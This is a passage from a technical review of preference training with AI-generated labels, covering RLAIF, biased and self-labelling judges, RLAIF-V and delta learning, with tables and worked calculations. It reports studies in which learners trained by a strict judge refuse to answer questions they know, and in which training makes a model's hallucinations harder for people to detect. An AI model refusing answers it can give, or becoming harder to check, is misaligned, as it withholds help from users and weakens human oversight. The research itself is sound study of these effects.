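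In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* measured how often three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. The last two columns below are calculated as if every disagreement were a randomly flipped label and the true reward margin were 1.0, which gives the better response a 73.1% chance of being preferred.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Chose the same position after a swap | Margin left from 1.0 | Pairs needed per clean pair |
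|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | 0.45 | 4.4 |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | 0.24 | 15.5 |

For the smallest labeller, $e$ is 0.373 and $1-2e$ is 0.254, so the observed win rate is $0.254 \times 0.731 + 0.373 = 0.559$. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a margin of $\log(0.559/0.441) = 0.24$. The smallest labeller needs about five times as many pairs as the largest to teach the same preference equally well.

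Treating disagreement with people as a flip rate is a simplification, because people agree with one another on only 73% to 77% of comparisons in this dataset, so some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. Google's researchers reduced this noise by measuring agreement only on pairs where the annotators were confident. If the human errors are random and independent of the labeller's, they inflate the last column by the same factor for every labeller, and the ratio of five doesn't change.

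A bigger problem with the simplification is that the errors have a pattern. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest labeller chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. They averaged the verdicts from both orders, but if position mostly decides the verdicts, the average contains little information about the summaries.

### Why more labels don't remove a bias

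Suppose a concise answer's true reward is 0.5 higher than a padded one's, so it should win 62% of comparisons. If the labeller makes random errors at the same rate as the smallest PaLM 2, the concise answer wins 53% of the time. If the labeller makes no random errors but adds 1.0 to the reward of the longer answer, the concise answer wins only 38% of the time.

With 100 pairs, the sampling error is about five points, so neither figure is very precise. With 10,000 pairs it is half a point, which is small enough to distinguish 53% from half. The learner therefore learns the right preference from the random labeller, but from the biased labeller it learns more firmly to prefer padding.

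Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, propose correcting such a bias with a small set of human labels. Their version of DPO computes the usual loss on the AI labels, then computes the loss on the human-labelled pairs twice, once with the AI labels and once with the human ones. The difference estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss, and the method subtracts it from the first loss.

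They also bound how far the corrected learner falls short of the best possible one. Leaving out a common factor, and a term that disappears when both sets of pairs come from the same known generator, the bound is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of AI labels, $n$ the number of human labels, $\nu$ the rate at which the two disagree, and $v$ a measure of how flexible the model is. More AI labels shrink only the term that contains $N$. The other term shrinks with more human labels or a labeller that agrees with people more often. With human labels alone, the corresponding term would be $\sqrt{v/n}$. By this bound, a human label used alongside AI labels is worth about 4.5 used alone when the labeller disagrees with people 22% of the time, and about 2.7 when it disagrees 37.3% of the time.

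In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues imitated a bad labeller by flipping 40% of the labels at random, which tests noise more than bias. One experiment on dialogue used a real weak labeller, Qwen3-1.7B, and the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in place of human annotators. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, about the same rate as the smallest PaLM 2 and its human annotators. The learner's win rate against reference answers began at 48.3%. It rose to 72.3% with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, 79.1% with the corrected method, and 83.7% with DPO on the stronger model's labels alone. So the weak labeller still helped a great deal, and the correction closed about 60% of the gap between DPO on the mixed labels and DPO on the stronger model's labels. Qwen3-30B-A3B also graded the results, which favours the methods that used more of its labels.

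### Labellers of the learner's own size

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tested how the labeller's size affects the learner, which was always the extra-small PaLM 2. With labels from the large PaLM 2, people preferred the learner's summaries to those it wrote before preference training 71% of the time. With labels from an extra-small PaLM 2, the figure was 68%. The difference isn't statistically significant, and after a correction for length both figures are 59%.

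The difference is smaller than the smaller labeller's fivefold penalty would suggest, probably mostly because the dataset is large. With about 92,000 comparisons, even at 15.5 noisy pairs for each clean one, the smallest labeller would supply the equivalent of nearly 6,000 clean pairs. The reward model trained on its labels agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out comparisons, slightly more often than the labeller itself had (62.7%, on a different set), as one would expect if some of the labeller's errors were random and averaged out.

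For dialogue, the labeller and the initial learner were the same model. The labeller scored each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. People preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 66% of the time. So the model could recognise better responses than it usually wrote, at least at the level of a small 2023 assistant.

Agreement with people is a rough guide to how useful labels are. The large labeller agreed with people 76.1% of the time with one prompt and 78.0% with another. By the formula, the worse labels should need only about 15% more pairs to match the better ones. However, people preferred the learner trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length, even though the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate than the other. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that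 the kind of errors matters as well as the number.

### One wrong answer or a whole category

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a large difference between scattered errors and errors that share a subject. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A learner earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, half a point for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. The graders included five open-weight judges of about the learners' size, a far stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and the true answer key.

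At the default setting, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the learners' answers, including many wrong ones, and the learners never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore also tried stricter settings. At the strictest, this judge accepted only about a third of the answers, and it rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct answers to training questions about the capitals of former states. After training, when asked questions it had never trained on, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. For example, it refused to name the capital of the Roman Empire but still named Kazakhstan's.

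The learner could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right. The judge rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the right answer for the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers rated above 98%.

To confirm the cause, they changed the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand in a milder version of the grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Overall accuracy and the share of refused questions would not have revealed the problem.

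Scattered mistakes did far less harm. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the learner memorised it for that question, but little of the effect carried over to new ones. The judge's knowledge hardly carried over either. Even with Sonnet or the answer key as the judge, training corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions, because a reward can only reinforce answers that the learner already gives. In this setting, avoiding a shared bias mattered much more than a stronger labeller's extra knowledge.

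The learner could also replace the judge with its own majority vote. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of learner and dataset, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training on the true answer key. These learners gave up only about a tenth of the former-state capitals. The vote failed where the learner was confidently wrong. On one dataset, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded too many errors. A lab therefore still needs some labelled questions to set the threshold.

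These results come from short questions with definite answers. Yue and Vance tried one task on refusing requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it was unclear whether blind spots spread the same way in that task.

### Labellers weaker than the learner

A tiny labeller can be useful if it is first trained on human labels. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M on part of a human-labelled dataset and used it to label the rest. In each pair, it marked as better the response that its DPO training had made relatively more likely. Learners 10 to 100 times its size, trained on these labels, matched or beat learners trained on the original human labels, as scored by a large separate reward model.

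Tao and Li found that a bigger labeller made little difference. They trained OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B on the same human-labelled data, and the three models' labels worked about equally well for training an OPT learner with 1.3 billion parameters. Labels from GPT-4, which was only prompted, worked no better. When OPT-125M disagreed with the human label, the response it chose was the better one nearly half the time. The small model may have smoothed out some of the annotators' random errors. But the method needs human labels to train the labeller, so a lab without any cannot use it.

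In weak-to-strong generalization, a large model learns from a small model's labels and ends up better than the small model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) studied this with 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 language tasks. The small models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the large ones 7 to 9 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
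| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Small supervisor, already trained on the task | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on the correct answers | 86.3% |

The result shows that a student can surpass its teacher, by 3.3 points here, even when its labels include all the teacher's mistakes. But the teacher was weaker only in size. Training on the task had made it more accurate than the untrained student, so the result doesn't show that a less accurate labeller can improve a learner.

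To find out why some pairs gained more than others, Goel and colleagues measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. An earlier, simpler version of the measure shows the idea. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their overlap is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

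The less the supervisor's and student's mistakes overlapped, the more the student gained (the correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap between the two models). On questions where the supervisor was right but even a student trained on correct answers was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time, so it had evidently learned some of what the supervisor knew. This suggests that a labeller of equal strength is most useful when it is good at different things from the learner, an advantage that a learner doesn't have when it labels its own answers.

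### When the judges all agree

Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight judges mark other models' written answers to hard exam questions as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher marks, even after allowing for the models' accuracy.

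Switching to another developer's labeller only partly reduces this problem. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, whoever had made them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. As open-weight models improve, a lab may find it harder to choose a labeller that detects its learner's mistakes.

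*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that part of the overlap may arise because many models train on other models' outputs. Models may also judge quality by the same mistaken standards. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), different models' ratings of classroom transcripts correlated much more strongly with one another than with those of expert human observers.

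Shared errors limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a higher correlation among the most accurate frontier judges. By the standard formula for averaging equally correlated votes, ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent ones. Adding more judges raises that number slowly, and never above $1/0.21 \approx 4.8$.

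A panel of judges can cancel their independent errors, but not the errors they share. Yue and Vance tested a panel in training. On one set of factual questions, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three others usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges at the strictest setting still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the learners gave up 85% to 95% of that category.

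### Repeating the loop

A self-rewarding model writes responses, judges them, trains on its own verdicts, and repeats the process with the improved model. The hope is that its judging improves along with its responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) supports this with a proof that the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of samples $n$, and that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds.

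This is encouraging for a lab with a weak first model, but the proof relies on the model's internal consistency and stability, and a model can be consistently wrong. A larger $n$ would not help Qwen3-8B detect an error that it misses both when revising an answer and when judging the revision.

Gains from a model's feedback on itself tend to stall. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly rewrites its own answers, the improvement usually levels off within a few rounds. Rewriting changes no weights, so this is only indirect evidence about training a model on its own feedback, but both depend on the model's ability to check its own work, which the same paper calls fragile. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, lists flawed self-generated feedback among the main obstacles, along with the loss of variety when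 a model trains on its own output.

A lab can get around this with information that the model doesn't already have. For example, Geng and colleagues rank two responses by the size of the models that wrote them, which requires no labeller. Users can also provide such information. In a smaller version of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the planted errors unaided, about 60% with a note that only flagged the answer as wrong, and 81% with a note that explained the correction. On real conversations, the user's follow-up message raised its success rate from 26% to 53%, although the researchers could check those fixes less reliably.

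## What did RLAIF-V show about peer and self labelling?

Yu and colleagues showed that a model can improve a great deal by training on labels from a labeller no stronger than itself, as long as the labeller only has to answer small yes-or-no questions. They wanted to reduce hallucination, which in an image-reading model means describing things the image doesn't show. They saw GPT-4V's labels as a stopgap and set out to get good ones from open-weight models. The paper came out in 2024 and appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2025.

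RLAIF-V reports two main experiments. In one, LLaVA-NeXT 34B labelled responses for LLaVA 1.5 7B, a smaller and older model from the same open-weight family. In the other, the open-weight model OmniLMM 12B labelled its own responses. The paper describes both as learning from peers, but the 34B labeller was much stronger than its learner. On MMStar, a general benchmark of 1,500 hard questions about images, it scored 51.6 and the learner scored 33.3. Only the OmniLMM experiment tests a labeller with no advantage over the learner.

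### How the labels are made

Each round of training starts with 4,000 instructions, which include questions about images and requests to describe them. The learner answers each one several times, with the same prompt and settings but a different random seed. The answers therefore share a style and differ mainly in what they say about the image.

A text-only language model then splits every response into claims that each state one fact, leaving out opinions. According to the appendix, this was Llama 3 8B, which Yu and colleagues had trained on 2,000 examples written by Llama 3 70B. The same model turns each claim into a question. For instance, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"

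The labeller looks at the image and answers each question. Its answer takes the form of two probabilities, $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$, and it rejects the claim if $p_{\text{no}}$ is the larger. The score of a response $y$ is minus the number of claims rejected:

$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}(y).$$

Two responses to the same instruction can form a preference pair if their scores differ, and the one with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen response. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per instruction. This score favours responses that make fewer claims, since they have fewer chances to be wrong. To counter that, they drop pairs with a very short chosen response until the chosen and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average.

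The learner trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated learner generates the responses for the next round. Over four rounds, a run uses 16,000 instructions and at most 32,000 pairs. The labeller doesn't change between rounds, so in the OmniLMM experiment the original model judges successively better versions of itself.

Collecting the data for the 7B learner took 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and training took six. Li and colleagues paid $0.004 per instruction for GPT-4V, and at that price labelling 16,000 instructions would have cost about $64. The comparison is rough, because that price covered only four responses per instruction and the 48 hours include writing the responses. But at this scale, saving money isn't a strong reason to use an open labeller.

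### Two captions, worked through

Suppose a photo shows a white cat asleep on a chair, a red kettle on a table and a wall clock at 11:20. The learner writes two captions:

- Caption A: "A white cat is asleep on a chair. There is a red kettle on the table, and the clock reads around 11:20. It looks like a peaceful home."
- Caption B: "A white cat is asleep on a chair. There are a red kettle and two cups on the table, and the clock reads around 10:10."

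The last sentence of caption A is an opinion, so the splitter drops it. The labeller answers questions about the rest, with probabilities invented here for illustration:

| Question | Caption | Yes | No | Labeller's verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a white cat asleep on a chair? | A and B | 0.97 | 0.02 | accept | true |
| Is there a red kettle on the table? | A and B | 0.93 | 0.05 | accept | true |
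| Does the clock read around 11:20? | A | 0.61 | 0.36 | accept | true |
| Are there two cups on the table? | B | 0.07 | 0.91 | reject | false |
| Does the clock read around 10:10? | B | 0.55 | 0.42 | accept | false |

Caption A scores 0 and caption B scores −1, so A becomes the chosen response. The labeller can't read the clock and missed one of B's two errors, but the pair is still in the right order. If it had also wrongly rejected 11:20, the captions would have tied at −1 and Yu and colleagues would have discarded the pair. To reverse the order, the labeller would have had to reject a true claim in A and miss both errors in B.

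### Results after training

The main test was Object HalBench, which counts how many image descriptions mention an object that isn't there. Human annotators also checked 146 responses from each model, a mix of descriptions and answers to short questions. Yu and colleagues built their own benchmark, RefoMB, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4V's, once for truthfulness and once overall. A score of 50 means parity with GPT-4V.

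| Model | Object HalBench: responses with a hallucination | Human evaluation: responses with a hallucination | RefoMB: truthfulness | RefoMB: overall | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 36.9 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| The same, after training on 34B labels | 10.5% | 44.5% | 47.2 | 22.5 | 35.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B (the labeller) | 12.6% | 53.4% | 44.4 | 35.4 | 51.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% | 52.7% | 44.7 | 18.5 | 39.7 |
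| The same, after training on its own labels | 4.5% | 35.6% | 58.1 | 28.3 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

After training, the 7B learner hallucinated less than its labeller on both tests. This is possible because the labeller answers narrow questions more accurately than it writes descriptions. OmniLMM improved for the same reason, although it was its own labeller.

The human evaluation is small. OmniLMM's improvement amounts to 25 responses out of 146, which is hard to explain by chance. OmniLMM's lead over GPT-4V is 15 responses, a little under two standard errors, and the 7B learner's lead over GPT-4V is only two responses.

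Yu and colleagues also used the trained models to choose among their own answers. After DPO, the log-ratio between the learner and its reference model works as a reward, because training has raised it for truthful responses. They divide it by the response's length $T$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The model writes many answers, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. When the trained OmniLMM chose among 16 answers, its hallucination rate in the human evaluation fell from 35.6% to 29.5%, but it had to generate 16 times as much text. Dividing the reward by answer length is needed because, in a test with LLaVA 1.5 7B, selection without it favoured answers about eight words shorter than average.

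Yu and colleagues also trained four other open-weight models on the self-labelled pairs from OmniLMM's first round. All four hallucinated less, and some improved more than OmniLMM had. A group without the hardware to run a labeller could therefore reuse another group's data, although the main results depend on pairs from the model being trained.

### Why it helped to split answers into claims

Yu and colleagues compared the claim-by-claim method with asking the labeller for one overall score per response, as most of the pipelines described earlier do. They also tried a weaker labeller and GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback. In each case they trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the same amount of data. "Agreement" is the share of pairs in which human evaluators thought the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one.

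| Source of the labels | Agreement | Responses with a hallucination after training | Accuracy on AMBER questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| 34B labeller, one score per response | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| 12B labeller, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| 34B labeller, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

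(AMBER is another hallucination benchmark, and its questions have yes-or-no answers.)

The 34B model was almost useless as a labeller when it had to grade whole responses. Its 66.7% agreement overstates its accuracy, because ties count as agreement and guessing would therefore score above 50%. When the same model answered smaller questions instead, the learner's hallucination rate fell by more than half. A developer who tries an open labeller with a prompt written for GPT-4 could easily conclude that open models can't label well.

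The labeller's strength still mattered. With claim splitting, the 12B labeller cut the rate to 33.0% and the 34B labeller cut it to 20.6%. The agreement figures are a less reliable way to compare the labellers. Those for Yu and colleagues' own labels are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each check may have covered as few as 30 pairs. In that case, the gap between 96.7% and 90.0% would be two pairs.

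The VLFeedback row compares two datasets that differ in both their labellers and their responses. GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, whose responses came from a pool of 12 models. RLAIF-V's responses came from the learner, and GPT-4V never judged them. RLAIF-V's advantage could therefore come entirely from whose responses it contains, so the row doesn't show that its labeller is better than GPT-4V.

A separate ablation suggests that this matters a lot. It used the prompts from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected hallucinations in models' answers.

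| Pairs for LLaVA 1.5 7B | Responses with a hallucination after training |
|---|---|
| Human-corrected answer against the original, from RLHF-V | 28.5% |
| Two of the learner's own answers, labelled by the 34B model | 10.1% |
| As above, but with the human-corrected answer as the chosen one | 25.7% |

Using the human-corrected answers as the chosen responses made those responses more accurate but made the learner worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that the learner picked up superficial differences between the corrected text and its own, which are easier to learn than whether an answer describes the image accurately. Similarly, when Li and colleagues always marked GPT-4V's answer as the winner, the learner copied its style. RLHF-V also contains no answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B. More than two-thirds of its answers came from two older models, which made different kinds of mistakes.

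Scoring an answer by the number of its claims that were rejected worked better than scoring it by the share rejected. In Yu and colleagues' test, the model trained with the count hallucinated in 13.3% of responses, compared with 27.1% for the model trained with the share. The two methods can rank the same answers differently. Suppose one answer has ten claims, two of them rejected, and another has four claims, one rejected. The longer answer ranks higher by share (20% against 25%), but the shorter one ranks higher by count.

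### What the training didn't improve

The trained OmniLMM scored 58.1 for truthfulness on RefoMB, beating GPT-4V, but only 28.3 overall. GPT-4 evidently judged its answers more accurate but less useful than GPT-4V's. On MMStar, OmniLMM gained 1.2 points but remained nearly ten behind GPT-4V. A labeller that only rejects false claims can't reward thorough or well-reasoned answers, so the training did little to encourage those qualities.

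The gains were also uneven within truthfulness. On the larger test portion of RefoMB, OmniLMM's score for questions about fine visual detail rose from 54.1 to 65.6, while its score for questions about text in the image went from 33.9 to 32.1. A model that can't read a sign can't tell that it has misread it. (There were only 28 questions about text, so the small fall means nothing.)

No closed model labelled the training data, but closed models were used in the evaluation. GPT-4 graded two of the tests, RefoMB and MMHal-Bench. For RefoMB, it was given a description of each image, about 700 words long, that GPT-4V had drafted and people had corrected. Yu and colleagues used these descriptions because GPT-4V often got the presence and number of objects wrong when it was given the images themselves. A human annotator agreed with 96 of 100 of GPT-4's verdicts, which is a good result, but GPT-4V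 is by now a weak model to compare against.

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, tested the 7B model on more benchmarks and found side effects that the original tests had missed. The model again did well on Object HalBench, hallucinating in 8.6% of responses, compared with 51.3% for untrained LLaVA 1.5. But its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.1% on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for answers that rely on language habits instead of the image, and from 61.9% to 42.4% on CV-Bench, which tests general visual ability. Part of the drop could come from answers in the wrong format, a problem Li and colleagues had with their DPO-trained model.

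Preference training doesn't have to cause such losses. Nam and Jeong's own method cut the Object HalBench rate to 4.0% and slightly raised both of the other scores. They feed the learner's captions to an image generator and have a judge list the objects that appear in both the original photo and the generated pictures. The learner then writes new captions with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the best- and worst-grounded captions to form a DPO pair. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is open-weight but about ten times the size of the learner, so this isn't peer labelling.

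### A 7B model as its own labeller

OmniLMM was already fairly accurate before it labelled its own responses. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried self-labelling with LLaVA 1.5 7B, which hallucinates far more. They noticed that the model might describe a potted plant in a long caption, then answer "No" when asked whether the image contained one. To count these contradictions, their method has the model write three responses and answer short questions about each. The model is then trained with DPO to prefer the response with fewer "No" answers.

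RLAIF-V first checked the answers by hand on a sample of 100 questions. When LLaVA 1.5 judged its own claim false, it was right 94% of the time about whether an object was present, but only 80% about attributes such as colour and 77% about relations such as one object being on top of another. Adding attribute and relation claims to the caption labels raised the share of AMBER captions with a hallucination from 12.5% to 15.2%.

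After one round of training on its own labels, the learner's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 53.6% to 4.7%, lower than the 10.5% the same model had reached with labels from the 34B model. But the self-labelled model did worse on MMHal-Bench, which asks about counting, comparison and relations as well as objects. It hallucinated in 44.8% of its responses, compared with 32.3% with the 34B labeller. A stronger labeller seems to help when the questions are harder, though the two projects also used different images and amounts of data.

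This self-labelling still relied partly on a closed model. A fixed rule extracted object claims from captions, but for answers to questions, Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the attribute and relation claims and phrase the questions. GPT-4 didn't judge anything, and Llama 3 8B did similar work for RLAIF-V, so an open model could probably replace it.

In Han and colleagues' AMBER results, RLAIF-V 7B did much better than before training on questions about whether an object is present. On questions about relations, however, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.4%, a drop that a single average can hide. Their own model's accuracy on these questions also fell, to 64.5%. Han and colleagues were comparing their method with a rival's, but RLAIF-V's relation scores agree with Nam and Jeong's finding that the model became worse at some visual tasks.

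A model can also avoid errors by saying less. Han and colleagues tried accepting a caption as the chosen response only if it made at least as many claims as the rejected one. With this condition, the learner mentioned 57.8% of the objects in the image, up from 50.2% without it, but the share of captions with a hallucination also rose, from 10.3% to 25.9%. The untrained model mentioned 51.0% of the objects and hallucinated in 36.4% of captions, so training reduced hallucinations either way, but the learner mentioned more objects than before only with the condition. Developers have to weigh the extra detail against the extra hallucinations.

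### How much a model can catch

Newer models can also recognise many of their own hallucinations, but far from all. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked LLaVA 1.5 7B and the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B about the objects in their own captions, one at a time. Across two datasets, the models rejected 44% to 62% of the objects they had made up. They confirmed the rest, often as confidently as they confirmed real objects.

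Labels that miss half of the errors can still work well, because missed errors mostly just reduce the amount of data. Suppose caption A is correct, caption B has two false objects, and the labeller has a 50% chance of catching each. It catches at least one, and so ranks the pair correctly, 75% of the time. In the other 25% of cases, the captions tie and the pair is dropped. False rejections are more harmful because they can reverse a pair's ranking, but they are rare for objects (about 6% of the "No" answers in Han and colleagues' check).

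The calculation assumes that the labeller misses errors at random. If it always accepts a certain kind of false object as real, captions with and without that object get the same score, so training does not correct the error.

The model's activations do contain some information about these errors. Wang and Lai trained a small classifier on the activations, without any human labels. It ranked 68% to 82% of the hallucinations that the model had confidently confirmed among the riskiest 35% of objects, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model had confirmed. Probing activations, as Mukherjee and Sitaram also do, might therefore give a self-labelling model a partly independent check on its labels. Wang and Lai use the classifier's judgements to remove objects while the model writes, rather than to train the model. When set to reject a fifth of all objects, their system cut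 Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucinations from 313 to 67 over 500 images, but also removed 47 of the 1,212 real objects the model had named.

Their results also suggest that RLAIF-V's rule for rejecting a claim may need adjusting. To flag the same 35% of objects, Wang and Lai had to reject anything with a "yes" probability below 0.75 for LLaVA 1.5 and below 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL. RLAIF-V rejects a claim only when "no" is likelier than "yes", so it would accept claims with a "yes" probability between 0.5 and these cutoffs.

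### Newer learners gain less

Most of these studies use LLaVA 1.5, a model from 2023 that hallucinates in about half of its descriptions. Han and colleagues also applied their method to three other models, whose Object HalBench rates were much lower to begin with:

| Learner, labelling itself | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 53.6% | 4.7% | 91% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 17.3% | 4.9% | 72% |
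| LLaVA-LLaMA3 8B | 12.1% | 7.7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.1% | 11.5% | 24% |

Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025, gained the least, although it started from about the same rate as LLaVA-NeXT, so its starting point can't fully explain the difference. Han and colleagues trained it with a setting that changed fewer weights, which may account for some of the gap. Qwen's remaining errors may also be mostly ones it judges correct. Self-labelling still raised its AMBER accuracy from 80.6% to 84.7%, but a current model is unlikely to match the 91% reduction.

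The gain is also harder to measure with newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, Wang and Lai found that 127 of the 440 hallucinations counted by a standard script weren't hallucinations. For example, the script treats the colour orange as a fruit and counts a dog when the caption says there is no dog. An error rate that includes such miscounts can't fall to zero, however good the labels are.

### Extending the method

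*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that a weak model may learn better from its own outputs than from a stronger model's. Training LLaVA 1.5 7B to imitate captions by Qwen3-VL-8B doubled the share of its AMBER captions with a hallucination, from 31.2% to 62.7%. Qwen's captions mention small details that LLaVA can't make out, so LLaVA apparently learned to guess at such details. Training it to imitate the best of its own captions instead lowered the rate from 31.2% to 15.4%.

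Their full method searches through many possible captions, builds preference pairs from the search and repeats this for three rounds. On Object HalBench, the 7B model's rate fell from 49.0% to 32.0%, then to 28.6% and 27.6%. A 13B version reached 5.4%. This isn't pure self-labelling, because one of the rewards comes from checking the caption against the dataset's true list of objects. In a one-round test without that reward, the model's judgement of its own sentences lowered the rate only to 45.6%. This may have helped less than Han and colleagues' check because judging a whole sentence at once is harder than judging whether one object is present.

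Two models can also check each other. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses two open-weight Qwen3-VL models to verify a caption's attributes and relations one by one, and counts a verdict only if both agree. This should help with the kinds of claims that a single 7B model judges poorly. But both verifiers come from the same developer, and Kim and colleagues found that models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes.

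It is less clear how to split a chain of reasoning, because a step can be false even when the claims before it are true. *Vision-SR1* (2025) splits the task into two parts. The model first describes the image in enough detail that someone could answer the question without seeing it, then reasons from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both parts, with no outside model to check the visual part. The researchers report better visual reasoning and fewer hallucinations. But a description can be sufficient to answer the question and still contain false details irrelevant to it, so this reward is less strict than a check of every claim.

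Fewer errors also don't guarantee that people can find the ones that remain. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching reference answers. Its accuracy rose, but ten people looking for hallucinations in its descriptions caught 60% of them, compared with 70% before this training. The researchers then penalised wrong answers more heavily on questions that people find hard to check. Detection rose to 77%, and accuracy on those questions went from 56.8% to 65.1%. Yu and colleagues' score counts every rejected claim equally, so a wrong colour that anyone would notice lowers the score as much as a wrong material that hardly anyone would.

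## Can preference training work without a judge?

DPO trains on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, but a judge doesn't have to do the marking. If one generator usually writes better answers than another, a developer can always mark the better generator's answer as chosen. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two responses. They hypothesise that a model can improve even when neither response is better than what it already writes.

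### Learning from two poor examples

In one experiment, they used the number of bold headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality, because it is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. They trained copies of it on answers with fewer headings than that:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
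| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the learner down towards its examples. DPO instead pushed it in the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected responses, far past anything in the data, until it made nearly every word a heading. This is good for a lab with only weak data, but it also means DPO can exaggerate any consistent difference between them, including unwanted ones.

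Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated about as high as Llama 3.2 3B or higher. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO to train it to prefer those same responses over worse ones raised the score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

### The test against GPT-4o's labels

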